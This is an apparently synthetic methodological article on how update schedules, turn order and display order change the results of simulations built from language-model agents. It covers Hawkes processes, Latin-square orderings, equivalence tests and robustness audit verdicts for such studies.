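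If other settings are responsible, the effect of the activation rate depends on them, so testing it in a single configuration isn't enough. In the October results, the effect of the prompt similarly depended on the model. Rewriting the agents' personas from bullet points into prose shifted stance assortativity by 0.194 with GPT-5.2, nearly three times as much as changing the activation rate, but by only 0.002 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

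### More activity or different timing?

Raising the activation rate changes several things at once. Over 15 rounds, an agent acts 4.5 times on average at an activation probability of 0.3 and 7.5 times at 0.5. The final network therefore contains more interactions, and agents have more posts to react to.

The activation rate also affects the feed. Agents in the May study have eight neighbours on average, so about 2.4 neighbours are active per round at the lower rate and 4 at the higher one. If every active neighbour posts once, five posts cover about two rounds at the lower rate but little more than one at the higher rate. Agents at the higher rate would then see newer posts and miss more of the older ones.

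A researcher could separate timing from the amount of activity by comparing 15 rounds at an activation rate of 0.3 with nine rounds at 0.5. Agents would act 4.5 times on average in both conditions. Scaling the feed's length with the activation rate would also keep the period it covers roughly constant.

Both rates apply equally to all agents, whereas some users of real platforms are more active than others. If agents with extreme views were active more often than moderates, they would appear in more feeds, and the pattern of interactions could change even if the average activation rate stayed the same. In the older opinion model that Alizadeh and Cioffi-Revilla tested, giving radicals more encounters reduced the number of extremists, but agents in that model could change their opinions. Where views are fixed, radicals can't become more moderate, so the same schedule could have a very different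 effect.

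## Which schedule suits which research question?

Researchers have to base a simulation's schedule on the real process it represents, especially on what people in that process know when they act. They can't tell from the code whether agents should take turns, or whether agents should be active in 30 or 50 per cent of rounds.

A synchronous update correctly represents a sealed-bid auction, even when the bids arrive days apart, because no bidder sees another's bid. The same is true of a secret ballot that stays open all day. A sequential update fits a roll-call vote better, because members answer aloud one after another and later voters know how earlier ones voted. Laws can also set the timing, as Western Australia's petrol-price rule does.

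Huberman and Glance objected to synchronous updates because most societies have no global clock. That is a good reason not to use them by default, but a common deadline has the same effect as a clock if nobody sees anyone else's choice until the deadline has passed.

### Why random order isn't neutral

Researchers with no particular order in mind often shuffle the agents in each step. Every agent then has the same chance of each position, but it can take many steps for the agents to hold each position about equally often. If five agents speak in a fresh random order for four rounds, each agent has a 41 per cent chance of never speaking first. In 81 per cent of runs, at least one agent speaks first more than once.

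Running the simulation many times evens out which agent benefits from the speaking order, but in every round the fifth speaker has still read four more messages than the first. If this affects the group's decision, it does so in every run. For example, the two agents that copy each other always reach agreement under shuffling but never under synchronous update.

Synchronous updates avoid this but prevent agents from reacting until the next step. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Before-Speak*, point out that agents replying in parallel can't address what others say in the same round and may repeat each other's points. They also criticize ordinary turn-taking, because calling agents only on their turn leaves out how listeners change their minds while others speak.

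### Conversations and meetings

*Automated Social Science* (2024) argues that any multi-agent simulation needs a speaking order, because one agent must finish before the next begins. This is true of conversation, though not of sealed bids or secret ballots.

People in conversation rarely speak in a preset order. Under the turn-taking rules that *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) takes from conversation research, the current speaker can choose who goes next. If they don't, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue.

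Other settings have their own speaking patterns. In a classroom, the teacher usually does most of the talking, though this depends on the activity. In *Automated Social Science*, a language model chooses a suitable speaking protocol from a menu for each scenario. A researcher comparing two scenarios should check that the model chose the same protocol for both, since a difference in protocol could otherwise explain any difference in the results.

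*Beyond What to Say* (2026), a paper on agents that play the party game Werewolf, explains that a text chat message is complete as soon as someone posts it. An agent has no end of a turn to wait for, so it has to decide at every moment whether to write. A fixed rotation that requires a message on every turn would make agents write when a person might have stayed silent.

Yang and colleagues compared self-selected turns with a fixed rotation in simulated town hall meetings about a solar panel mandate. At each interval, all six agents privately rated how far the discussion conflicted with their views and how risky it felt to speak, and then one agent spoke. Under self-selection, each agent estimated how many seconds it needed to think, and from the agents that wanted to speak, the program picked the one with the shortest estimate.

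The private ratings strongly predicted which agents wanted to speak, but only weakly predicted which of them got a turn. The turn rule mattered much more. Agents that wanted to speak had 3.34 times the odds of doing so under self-selection as under rotation, which is about what the rules alone would produce. Rotation gives each of six agents a one-in-six chance of having the turn at a given moment, while self-selection divides the turns among the agents that want them. Self-selection therefore multiplies a volunteer's odds by 5 when there are two volunteers and by 2.5 when there are three.

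Self-selection also raised the agents' private ratings of perceived conflict by 0.13 and of pressure to stay silent by 0.145, on scales from 0 to 1. A study of why people keep quiet could therefore reach different conclusions under the two turn rules, even if it used only these ratings.

### Bursts of activity on social media

People use social media at irregular times, and one post often prompts others. The Hawkes process mentioned earlier captures this, because each event makes further events more likely. In its basic form, the activation rate at time t is

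λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − t_i)).

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum covers all earlier events. An event at time t_i raises the rate by α, and this increase fades at rate β.

*POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a Hawkes process to simulate controversies on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Both news events and users' own actions raise the activation rate, but a news event raises it 16 times as much as a user's action, and its effect fades 32 times more slowly.

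The researchers tested the Hawkes process on a controversy from May 2025 about a public figure's luxury jewellery, using 1,530 agents and 276 ten-minute steps. When they replaced it with uniform activation, which calls the same number of agents at every step, the correlation between simulated and real activity fell from 0.809 to 0.235. The vocabulary and the network of interactions also became less realistic. However, the mix of likes, reposts, comments and posts moved slightly closer to the real one, from a distance of 0.193 to 0.177. The error in average sentiment hardly changed.

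Much of the drop in correlation was inevitable, because a program that calls the same number of agents at every step can hardly produce a surge. The Hawkes version also had an advantage, since Zhang and colleagues fed in external events from a preset timeline and tuned the settings by hand. The comparison therefore shows that the Hawkes process can fit a known controversy, not that it could predict a new one. They made this comparison for only one of their three controversies.

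In the jewellery controversy, the correlation with real activity barely depended on how the agents reasoned. It was 0.808 with rule-based agents that used no language model, and between 0.799 and 0.809 with three ways of using one. The type of agent mattered a little more in the other two controversies, where correlations ranged from 0.681 to 0.750 and from 0.664 to 0.727. A close match to real activity can therefore come mostly from the schedule, so it is weak evidence that the agents behave like people.

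Uniform activation might be adequate for measuring average sentiment, but it would be a bad choice for studying how quickly a controversy grows. A Hawkes process builds surges into the schedule, so it is poorly suited to testing whether surges can arise from the agents' decisions alone.

### Comparing four timing rules

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* tested four timing rules on email records from the energy company Enron, using the same prompts for each. The table shows the gap between simulated and real email on three measures, so lower numbers are better.

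| When agents check their email | Daily rhythm | Weekend activity | Two-way contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents every three hours | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| When the agent says it will next check | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| At random, following each person's past activity by hour of day | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Hawkes process fitted to past email | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Letting agents choose their own times worked better than fixed intervals on all three measures, although it still missed much of the daily rhythm. Sampling from past hours improved the daily rhythm but did not account for the difference between weekdays and weekends. The weekend figures are the least certain, because each is an average of four eight-day runs with one weekend per run.

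A Hawkes process with no language model matched the daily rhythm even more closely, with an error of 0.08, but was worse at reproducing short sequences of messages and replies. A study that only needs realistic timing may therefore not need language model agents.

A simulation can combine a timer with the agent's own judgement about whether to act. In *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026), a Hawkes process generates candidate times for an agent to act, and the language model confirms or declines. This saves many model calls, but an agent can never act at a time the process hasn't generated, however urgent the situation.

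In simulations of rumours, messages can set the schedule. Pan and colleagues describe models in which an agent acts when a neighbour's message reaches it, passes the information on and then waits. The program typically works outwards from the source one link at a time, so a message takes equally long to cross every link unless the researcher adds delays.

### Agents that choose when to log in

*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* uses self-reported login times to study whether online messages persuade people to vote. It simulates about 20,000 users in the month before an election, with each round representing a day. Agents first log in at random times. After each session, an agent chooses to wait between 0 and 6 rounds, based on its persona and engagement. The program then adds random noise to that wait.

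This method lets some users be more active than others without requiring activity data. The email comparison suggests that language models are poor at predicting daily rhythms, but that matters little when each round lasts a day.

A bigger concern is that the message being tested could change the schedule. Agents see it whenever they log in, so a message that makes them more engaged could bring them back to see it again sooner. The measured effect would then combine persuasion with extra exposure. Reusing the login times from a run without the message would remove the extra exposure.

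Across all conditions and seeds, between 3,719 and 3,898 of 19,785 agents were active in the last round before the election. The message therefore had little effect on how many agents were active by then, although it could have changed which ones were. The final measure of voting intention covers only these agents, about a fifth of them all. They may have been more engaged than the rest. Turnout is a safer measure because the program prompts every eligible agent on election day to report whether it voted.

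### Does speaking by urgency remove the advantage of position?

*Agent Sociodrama* (Qi, Zhang and Yoon, 2026) lets agents influence the order in which they speak. At the start of each round, every agent privately rates its urgency from 0 to 10. It also decides whether to speak publicly, privately or not at all, whom to address and roughly what to say. The agents then speak from most to least urgent, and each sees the earlier public messages before writing its own.

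Qi and colleagues argue that fixed and random orders favour later speakers, who have more context, and that ordering by urgency avoids advantages that come only from position. Having agents decide privately whether to speak does help, because they can't wait to hear the others first. But the agents still write their messages one after another, so ordering by urgency only changes who gets each position, and the last speaker still has more context than the first.

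Scheduling by urgency may also give the same agents the same positions round after round, because each agent's prompt includes its persona when it rates its urgency. One persona in the study is dominant and "takes the floor early", while another is reserved and "yields to louder members". *Who Speaks Next?* (2024), which uses a similar rating in murder mystery games, also assumes that a character's personality affects the rating.

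Suppose a dominant agent's ratings average 8, those of three other agents average 6, and all the ratings vary independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The dominant agent would speak first in about 82 per cent of rounds, compared with 25 per cent under a random order. If opening the discussion lets an agent frame it, as in the debates run by Xu and colleagues, the dominant agent would have a lasting advantage. If hearing more before speaking matters most, as in Kikuta's travel meetings, the reserved agents would benefit. Either bias would persist across extra runs with the same personas.

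The experiments don't test the claim because they never change the speaking order alone. The comparison version uses a fixed order, but it also makes all discussion public and stops updating the agents' emotions and relationships. In one task, four agents had to pool private information to choose the best student council candidate. With the same starting personas, GPT-5-mini teams succeeded in 2 of 12 runs using the full system and in all 12 using the fixed-order version. Regular public turns may have helped by giving reserved agents more chances to share what they knew, but any of the other changes could also explain the gap.

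Ordering turns by urgency is reasonable for studying how confident people come to dominate meetings, where turns are rarely equal. It works poorly for comparing how persuasive different personas are, because changing an agent's persona may also change when it speaks.

### Matching settings to schedules

The alternatives in this table are realistic variations on each setting.

| Setting | Defensible main schedule | Plausible alternative |
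|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids or secret ballots | Synchronous update | Sequential update in which some earlier choices leak out |
| Reproduction of a laboratory experiment | The experiment's own timing | Irregular individual times, as outside the laboratory |
| Meeting with a chair | Sequential turns in the order the chair would use | A fresh random order each round |
| Informal conversation | Sequential turns that agents claim for themselves | A fresh random order, with agents free to pass |
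| Group chat | Every agent decides after each message whether to write | A Poisson clock for each agent |
| Social media, with activity data | A fitted Hawkes process, with agents free to decline | Poisson clocks with the same average rates |
| Social media, without activity data | Poisson clocks with unequal rates | Self-reported login times |
| Spread of a rumour | Agents act when a message reaches them | The same, with random delays |
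| Online shops setting prices | A Poisson clock for each shop, with rivals' current prices visible | Simultaneous updates at a fixed time each day |

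## How can a study test whether its result depends on the schedule?

The basic test is to run a simulation under its main schedule and under a plausible alternative, then compare the results. The comparison has to be fair and large enough to reveal a difference that matters. For example, the asynchronous rerun of the simulation in *Physics of Agents* was not entirely fair, because agents updated only half as often as in the synchronous version.

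### State the claim

Before running anything, a researcher should write down a claim that the results could show to be false. "The agents cooperate" is too vague. A claim such as "letting the agents talk raises cooperation by at least 10 percentage points" is specific enough for anyone to tell whether it fails under a new schedule.

The researcher also needs to decide whether timing is part of the claim. If the claim is about sealed bids, a rerun in which later bidders see earlier bids tests a different claim. The order in which the program calls the agents and the display order are still worth testing, because neither should affect the conclusion. If the claim is that language model agents cooperate in general, it also has to hold when they act at different times.

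The October study by Ye and colleagues shows why the claim needs a threshold. The activation rate changed how much agents kept to their own opinion group. But there was no set level at which this counted as an echo chamber, so the researchers could not conclude whether their network produced echo chambers.

### Write down the schedule

Agent-based modellers have had a standard format for describing their models since 2006, called ODD (overview, design concepts and details). The OpenABM website lists its seven elements, including "Process Overview and Scheduling". In guidance for a later version, Railsback and Ayllón (2020) tell modellers not to skip elements or make ad hoc changes. When modellers follow this guidance, readers know where to find the schedule.

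ODD predates language model agents, so it has no place for prompts or model calls. ODD+LLM, the extension that Downes and colleagues proposed in November 2026, adds five blocks of items for these. The parts of a schedule are spread across several of these blocks.

| Part of the schedule | Where it goes in ODD+LLM |
|---|---|
| Length of a step, who acts when, order within a step | Scheduling and activation |
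| Whether model calls run one at a time or concurrently | Execution concurrency and ordering |
| Which messages each agent can see | Communication channel and visibility |
| Order of past events and other material in the prompt | Component order |
| What happens when a reply is unusable, and what other agents then see | Failure action and cascade |
| Settlement rule | No item of its own, but it fits ODD's original scheduling element |

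A schedule description can be ambiguous even when the items are filled in. In a worked example, Downes and colleagues describe the schedule of a naming game as "random-pair-per-step, sequential within step". A reader could take this to mean that the second player sees the first player's choice, although both choose simultaneously according to the prompt. Stating what each agent has seen when it acts would remove the ambiguity.

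Researchers should report the rate of unusable replies for each schedule, because these failures can be mistaken for an effect of timing. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations of Ye and colleagues, the program records a defection if it can't read an agent's reply after one retry. If a sequential schedule made prompts longer and replies harder to read, measured cooperation would fall even if the agents were just as willing to cooperate. In the naming game, the failure rate was 0.4 per cent, or 127 of about 32,000 calls, which is too low to matter much.

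Few published papers contain this much detail. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 simulations and counted an average of about 25 choices left open in each. Of the items on how prompts are built and replies are read, 77 per cent were not fully determined.

### Give every agent the same number of activations

A good comparison includes at least one schedule that changes the information available to agents when they act, such as a sequential update if the main schedule is synchronous. Each agent should act equally often under every schedule, unless the researcher wants to test unequal activity.

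When agents update at random times, changing the schedule can also change how often each agent updates. In the pricing model of Conjeaud and colleagues, each seller updates at an average rate of λ(1 + q)/2, where λ is the combined rate of the two sellers' clocks and q is the probability that one seller's update triggers the other's. With λ = 1, each seller averages 100 updates in 100 units of time when the sellers always reprice together, but only 50 when they reprice independently. The independent run therefore has to last twice as long to give each seller the same average number of updates.

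Lengthening the run creates a new problem if the environment changes by itself. In a fishing simulation, doubling the number of months also doubles the fish's chances to reproduce. It would be better to keep the number of months fixed and have the agents act more often each month.

Random draws with replacement equalize activations only on average. With four agents and 40 draws, each agent acts ten times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so one agent could easily act seven times and another 13. To get an irregular order with equal activity, the program can list each agent's name ten times, shuffle the 40 entries and activate the agents in that order. An agent may still act twice in a row, but all four act exactly ten times.

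### Permute the acting order

Four agents can act in 24 orders. If each agent acts once in each of ten rounds, with one model call per action, 30 runs of one order take 1,200 calls. Testing all 24 orders, as Bajaj and colleagues did with two of their models, would take 28,800 calls. A balanced set of four orders would take 4,800.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
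| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

A balanced Latin square is a set of turn orders in which each agent takes each position once and directly follows every other agent once. Simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) also gives every agent each position, but it is a weaker test because all four orders repeat the same cycle from different starting points. Over ten rounds, B acts directly after A in nearly every round of every run.

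The balanced set also can't separate the effect of opening from the effect of having the last word, because agent A opens only in the order that C closes. In a design like the loan committee, where the last agent makes the decision, the researcher needs at least 12 orders to cover every combination of opener and closer, which would take 14,400 calls.

If all the agents have the same model, persona and goals, the 24 orders differ only in the agents' labels. One order is then enough to compare positions, and a second with the labels swapped shows whether the labels matter.

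Shuffling the turn order in every run is a good precaution, but it only averages position effects. In Ye and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, the program called the two agents in random order each round to reduce lasting position effects. To measure such an effect, a researcher also has to log the order and compare results by position.

### Shuffle display order separately

The two-by-two design described earlier separates the effects of acting order and display order. A study with fewer resources can instead have the program shuffle the messages independently for each prompt, with names and turn numbers attached, and log the order used.

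A researcher can also test display order on single prompts before paying for full runs. Downes and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the two-name version of the naming game. They wrote out several possible memories and asked the model 300 times what a player with each memory would choose. After two mismatches, the model favoured the name M over Q by 20.0 points when the prompt listed the latest interaction first, but by only 2.1 points when it listed the oldest first.

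Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points. Two other variants that could not have affected these prompts gave 22.7 and 25.7 points, so the noise seems to be a few points. In full simulations, however, M won 35 per cent of runs with the latest interaction first and 45 per cent with the oldest first, a difference not distinguishable from chance with 20 runs per variant.

### How many runs are enough?

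Suppose average cooperation has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across runs of the same schedule. With 30 runs per schedule, the standard error of the difference between two schedules is 15 × √(2/30), or 3.9 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is about ±7.6 points. If the first schedule produced 60 per cent cooperation and the second 55 per cent, the data would be compatible with anything from a 13-point advantage for the first to a 3-point advantage for the second.

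The run has to be the unit of analysis because choices in the same run influence each other. Thirty runs with four agents and ten rounds contain 1,200 choices. If each choice were an independent coin toss, average cooperation would have a standard deviation between runs of only about 8 points, not 15. Treating the choices as independent would shrink the confidence interval to ±4.0 points and make small differences look significant.

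When a study includes several schedules, the researcher should compare the variation between schedules with the variation between seeds. Suppose four schedules, each run 30 times, produce average cooperation of 52, 58, 61 and 69 per cent. The variance of these averages is 50. If the standard deviation between seeds is 15 points, seed differences alone would produce a variance of 15²/30, or 7.5. That leaves 42.5 for the schedules, which is a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

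In this example, the seed affects a single run more than the schedule does (15 points versus 6.5). Averaging over 30 runs reduces the effect of the seed to 2.7 points but leaves the effect of the schedule unchanged, so running more seeds can't make up for using only one schedule.

The gap between the highest and lowest averages can be misleading because it grows with the number of schedules compared. If the schedule had no effect and each order were run 30 times, the best and worst of 24 orders would still differ by about 11 points on average. With four orders, the expected gap would be just under 6 points.

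### Why "not significant" does not mean "robust"

If the true difference between two schedules is 5 points, a study with 30 runs of each has only about a 25 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. A non-significant result from such a study therefore doesn't show that the schedule has no effect.

Downes and colleagues ran the naming game under two schedules. The main one draws one random pair of agents at a time. The variant pairs up all 24 agents in every round, so that each acts equally often. M won 7 of 20 runs (35 per cent) under the main schedule and 11 of 20 (55 per cent) under the variant. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and the researchers rightly describe the difference as within noise.

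But the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +50 points, so the result is consistent with no effect or a very large one. An experiment would need roughly 95 runs per schedule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. In May, Ye and colleagues called their null result for the activation rate "not proof of robustness", and their October study supported that caution.

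To show that two schedules give practically the same result, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The first step is to choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter for the claim. The standard test then declares the schedules equivalent if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within that margin. If the true difference is zero, the number of runs needed per schedule is

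n = 2σ²(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the margin. The number 1.645 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, and 1.282 to an 80 per cent chance of correctly declaring it. With σ = 15 and δ = 5, n is about 155.

With only 30 runs per schedule, the 90 per cent interval is ±6.4 points, so the study could not show equivalence within a 5-point margin even if the two averages were identical. Showing equivalence within 10 points would take only about 39 runs per schedule.

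The number of runs needed depends heavily on the standard deviation, so it is worth estimating that from a small pilot first. Doubling it from 15 to 30 points would raise the requirement from 155 to about 620 runs per schedule. Pairing runs across schedules can lower the requirement, because two runs that start from the same seed can share the same personas and network, which removes some of the noise. With a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs, 78 pairs would be enough. However, the program's seed usually doesn't control the language model's own randomness, so the actual correlation may be much lower.

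### Does the treatment effect survive?

Many studies compare two conditions, such as agents that can talk and agents that can't. In these studies, a new schedule may change the average level of cooperation without changing the conclusion. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes of rerunning such a study with agents acting in sequence.

| | Cooperation without talking | Cooperation with talking | Effect of talking |
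|---|---|---|---|
| Original synchronous study | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Sequential rerun, outcome 1 | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Sequential rerun, outcome 2 | 70% | 72% | 2 points |

In the first outcome, the new schedule raises cooperation by 15 points, but talking helps as much as before. A claim that talking helps would still hold, but a claim that these agents typically cooperate 60 per cent of the time would not. In the second outcome, talking barely raises cooperation under the new schedule, perhaps because agents that see each other's moves have less need to talk.

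This comparison needs more data than a simple comparison of two schedules, because it is a difference between two differences. With 30 runs in each of the four conditions and the same standard deviation of 15 points, the interval is ±10.7 points. Narrowing it to ±7.6 points takes 60 runs per condition, or 240 in total, while the simple comparison reaches that precision with 60 in total.

### Prompt format as a yardstick

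A schedule effect of 10 or 20 points is easier to judge by comparing it with the effects of other technical choices. In the best-known comparison, an October study by Ye and colleagues, two copies of GPT-5.2 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Both agents had the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximize long-term payoff. They cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when the prompt described this persona in ordinary sentences, but 23.0 per cent of the time when it used a bullet list, a drop of 75.2 points (95 per cent interval 62.0 to 88.3).

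The wording differed slightly, since the list had a separate line telling the agent to stay strategic and competitive. That line can't explain the drop by itself, because cooperation was 97 per cent in a third version that put the same instruction in a table. The largest gap between any two of the three formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

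For GPT-5.2, the format effect was larger than the 59-point range Bajaj and colleagues found across all 24 speaking orders with their most sensitive model. A researcher who changes the schedule should therefore leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the prompt has to describe the new schedule, the study also needs a control with the new wording and the old timing.

It also makes sense to repeat a schedule test with a second persona format. If agents cooperate 98 per cent of the time with the first format, no schedule can raise that figure by more than 2 percentage points, but a schedule could have a large effect with a second format if agents start at 23 per cent.

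Testing single agents can't replace testing the whole simulation, because interaction can magnify a small effect or hide a large one. Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 play against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates. Switching from sentences to bullet points changed its cooperation by 27.1 points on average against these programs, but by 75.2 points when two copies played each other. Switching from sentences to a table changed it by 58.9 points against the programs, but by only 1.2 points between copies. Interaction can probably magnify or hide order effects too.

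The width of the interval also shows why pilot runs matter. An interval of about ±13 points from 30 paired runs implies that the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of roughly 35 points. If a schedule comparison were equally noisy, showing that two schedules are equivalent to within 5 points would take about 420 pairs.

### Cheap sweeps with extracted policies

Some simulations are simple enough that a lookup table can replace most of the model calls. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) does this for the naming game with two words. Its agents use policies from four language models. Each policy gives the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory an agent could have. The policies come from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025).

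An agent remembers at most its last five interactions. If each interaction has four possible outcomes, depending on which word each player chose, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. The model's responses to a single set of prompts covering these memories can then replace live model calls in any number of runs. By comparison, a live simulation with 10,000 agents would need 20,000 model calls for every round of 10,000 interactions.

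Passaro and colleagues could therefore run each condition 1,000 times with up to 10,000 agents, and 300 times with 100,000. If two conditions are each run 1,000 times, the difference in how often a word wins has a 95 per cent confidence interval of at most ±4.4 percentage points.

The paper compares two ways of activating agents on a network. Under edge activation, the program picks a random connection and the agents at both ends interact. Under node activation, it picks a random agent and then one of that agent's neighbours. Both rules select well-connected agents more often, but to different degrees. On the paper's most uneven network, the best-connected group had about 55 connections per agent and the least-connected group had about four. By the paper's formula, the best-connected group interacts 12.6 times as often as the least-connected group under edge activation. A similar calculation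 for node activation gives a ratio of about 5.

This large change in who acts most often barely changed the outcome. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word usually won under both activation rules, on all four types of network and at all four population sizes. In the other two, the usual winner depended on the network, in the same way under both rules.

Whether agents kept meeting the same partners mattered much more in one case. With the Llama policy and the words "young" and "old", populations reached agreement in every run when each agent had four fixed neighbours, but never when the program reshuffled everybody's partners before each interaction.

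Extracted policies can test only some scheduling choices. Both activation rules draw one pair at a time, and both players choose without seeing the other's word, so the sweep doesn't test synchronous updates of the whole population or turn-taking within a pair. Display order is also fixed, because the policy reflects whatever order the original prompts used. Testing turn-taking within a pair would require new prompts that show the second player the first player's word.

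The method also quickly becomes unworkable as simulations grow more complex. With ten possible names instead of two, there are 100 outcomes per interaction and about 10 billion possible memories. If agents write free text, researchers cannot list every possible situation.

Passaro and colleagues report that in earlier tests, simulations with the policies closely matched those with live models. A new schedule can put agents in situations that were rare in those tests, where small errors in the policy would matter more. A sensible approach is to try many schedules with the policy, then rerun a few on the live model, including the two that differ most and at least one pair that appears equivalent. The policy runs should also cover several population sizes, since *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* found that group size changes the dynamics non-linearly.

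### From results to a verdict

Ye and colleagues developed TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), a list of things to vary, and the Social Simulation Audit Card, a form for recording the results. TRAILS separates changes to the simulated system from changes in how the prompt presents it. Turn order appears under both headings, which is reasonable because changing the order in which agents act can change what they know, while changing the display order changes only how the same information appears. The team's two case studies did not vary turn order, so they don't show how much it matters.

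The card has five steps. The researcher states the claim, sorts the planned changes, registers them and the criterion for success, reports the results, and limits the claim to what the evidence supports. To sort the changes, the researcher decides whether each one has a meaningful counterpart in the real setting or in social theory. The answer affects which of four verdicts the claim can receive. This table gives examples of the verdicts applied to schedules.

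| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The claim holds under every change tested, with enough coverage and precision | Talking raises cooperation by at least 10 points under synchronous, shuffled and irregular schedules |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some realistic conditions | Sellers collude only if they can see each other's current prices |
| Implementation-sensitive | A choice with no real counterpart changes the conclusion | The winning opinion changes when the program reverses its list of agents |
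| Inconclusive | The tests are too few or too imprecise | The interval is wider than the margin the researcher chose |

People can disagree about whether a change is realistic. Ye and colleagues classified the activation rate as irrelevant to their echo-chamber claim. But real social media users differ in how often they post, so another researcher could call the rate relevant and describe the result's dependence on it as a limit on the claim's scope. Researchers should therefore record their reasons for each classification before they see the results.

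A finding that a result is robust to scheduling applies only to the schedules, models and run lengths tested, and it doesn't show that people would behave like the agents.

### Do audits cost too much?

Small research groups may not have the resources to test every choice on several models. In their May paper, Ye and colleagues respond that the amount of testing should depend on the claim. A simulation used only to suggest hypotheses needs modest checks. One used to explain why a group cooperates needs more, and one used to recommend a policy needs the most. They advise researchers to concentrate on choices closely tied to the claimed mechanism, try a meaningful range of alternatives and list what they left untested. A claim about language model agents in general also needs evidence from several models.

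Detecting a large schedule effect takes far fewer model calls than ruling out a small one. In the example with four agents and ten rounds, five runs under each of two schedules take 400 calls and give an interval of about ±22 points, which is narrow enough to detect an effect as large as the 59-point range in the loan experiment. Thirty runs under each schedule take 2,400 calls, half of which are part of the original study. Showing equivalence within 5 points takes 12,400 calls.

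Researchers can therefore start with a small test and stop if the conclusion doesn't hold. They need the full equivalence test only if they claim that the schedule makes no practical difference. Otherwise, they can report the interval and limit the claim to the schedule they used. Simulations with thousands of agents cost far more per run, but researchers can often test the schedule on a smaller version first, as long as they don't assume that the result will hold at full size.

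### Reading a paper that ran no schedule test

When a paper reports results from only one schedule, these checks can help a reader judge how exposed its conclusion is:

- **Claim:** Does it apply only to the timing in the simulation, or also to people who act at other times?
- **Information:** Does the paper make clear what each agent had seen when it acted, and does the prompt describe the same timing as the code?
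- **Fixed positions:** Did the same agent always act first or appear first in prompts? If that agent also won most often, its position may be the reason.
- **Conflicts:** How often did agents try to do things that could not all happen, and what decided who succeeded?
- **Level or difference:** Is the main result an average, such as a cooperation rate, or a difference between two conditions that shared a schedule? An average is usually more exposed.
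- **Runs:** Did the authors treat whole runs as their data points, and is the effect large compared with order effects in similar simulations?
- **Code:** Could somebody reverse the order of the agents and run it again? For four agents and ten rounds, 30 such runs would take 1,200 model calls.
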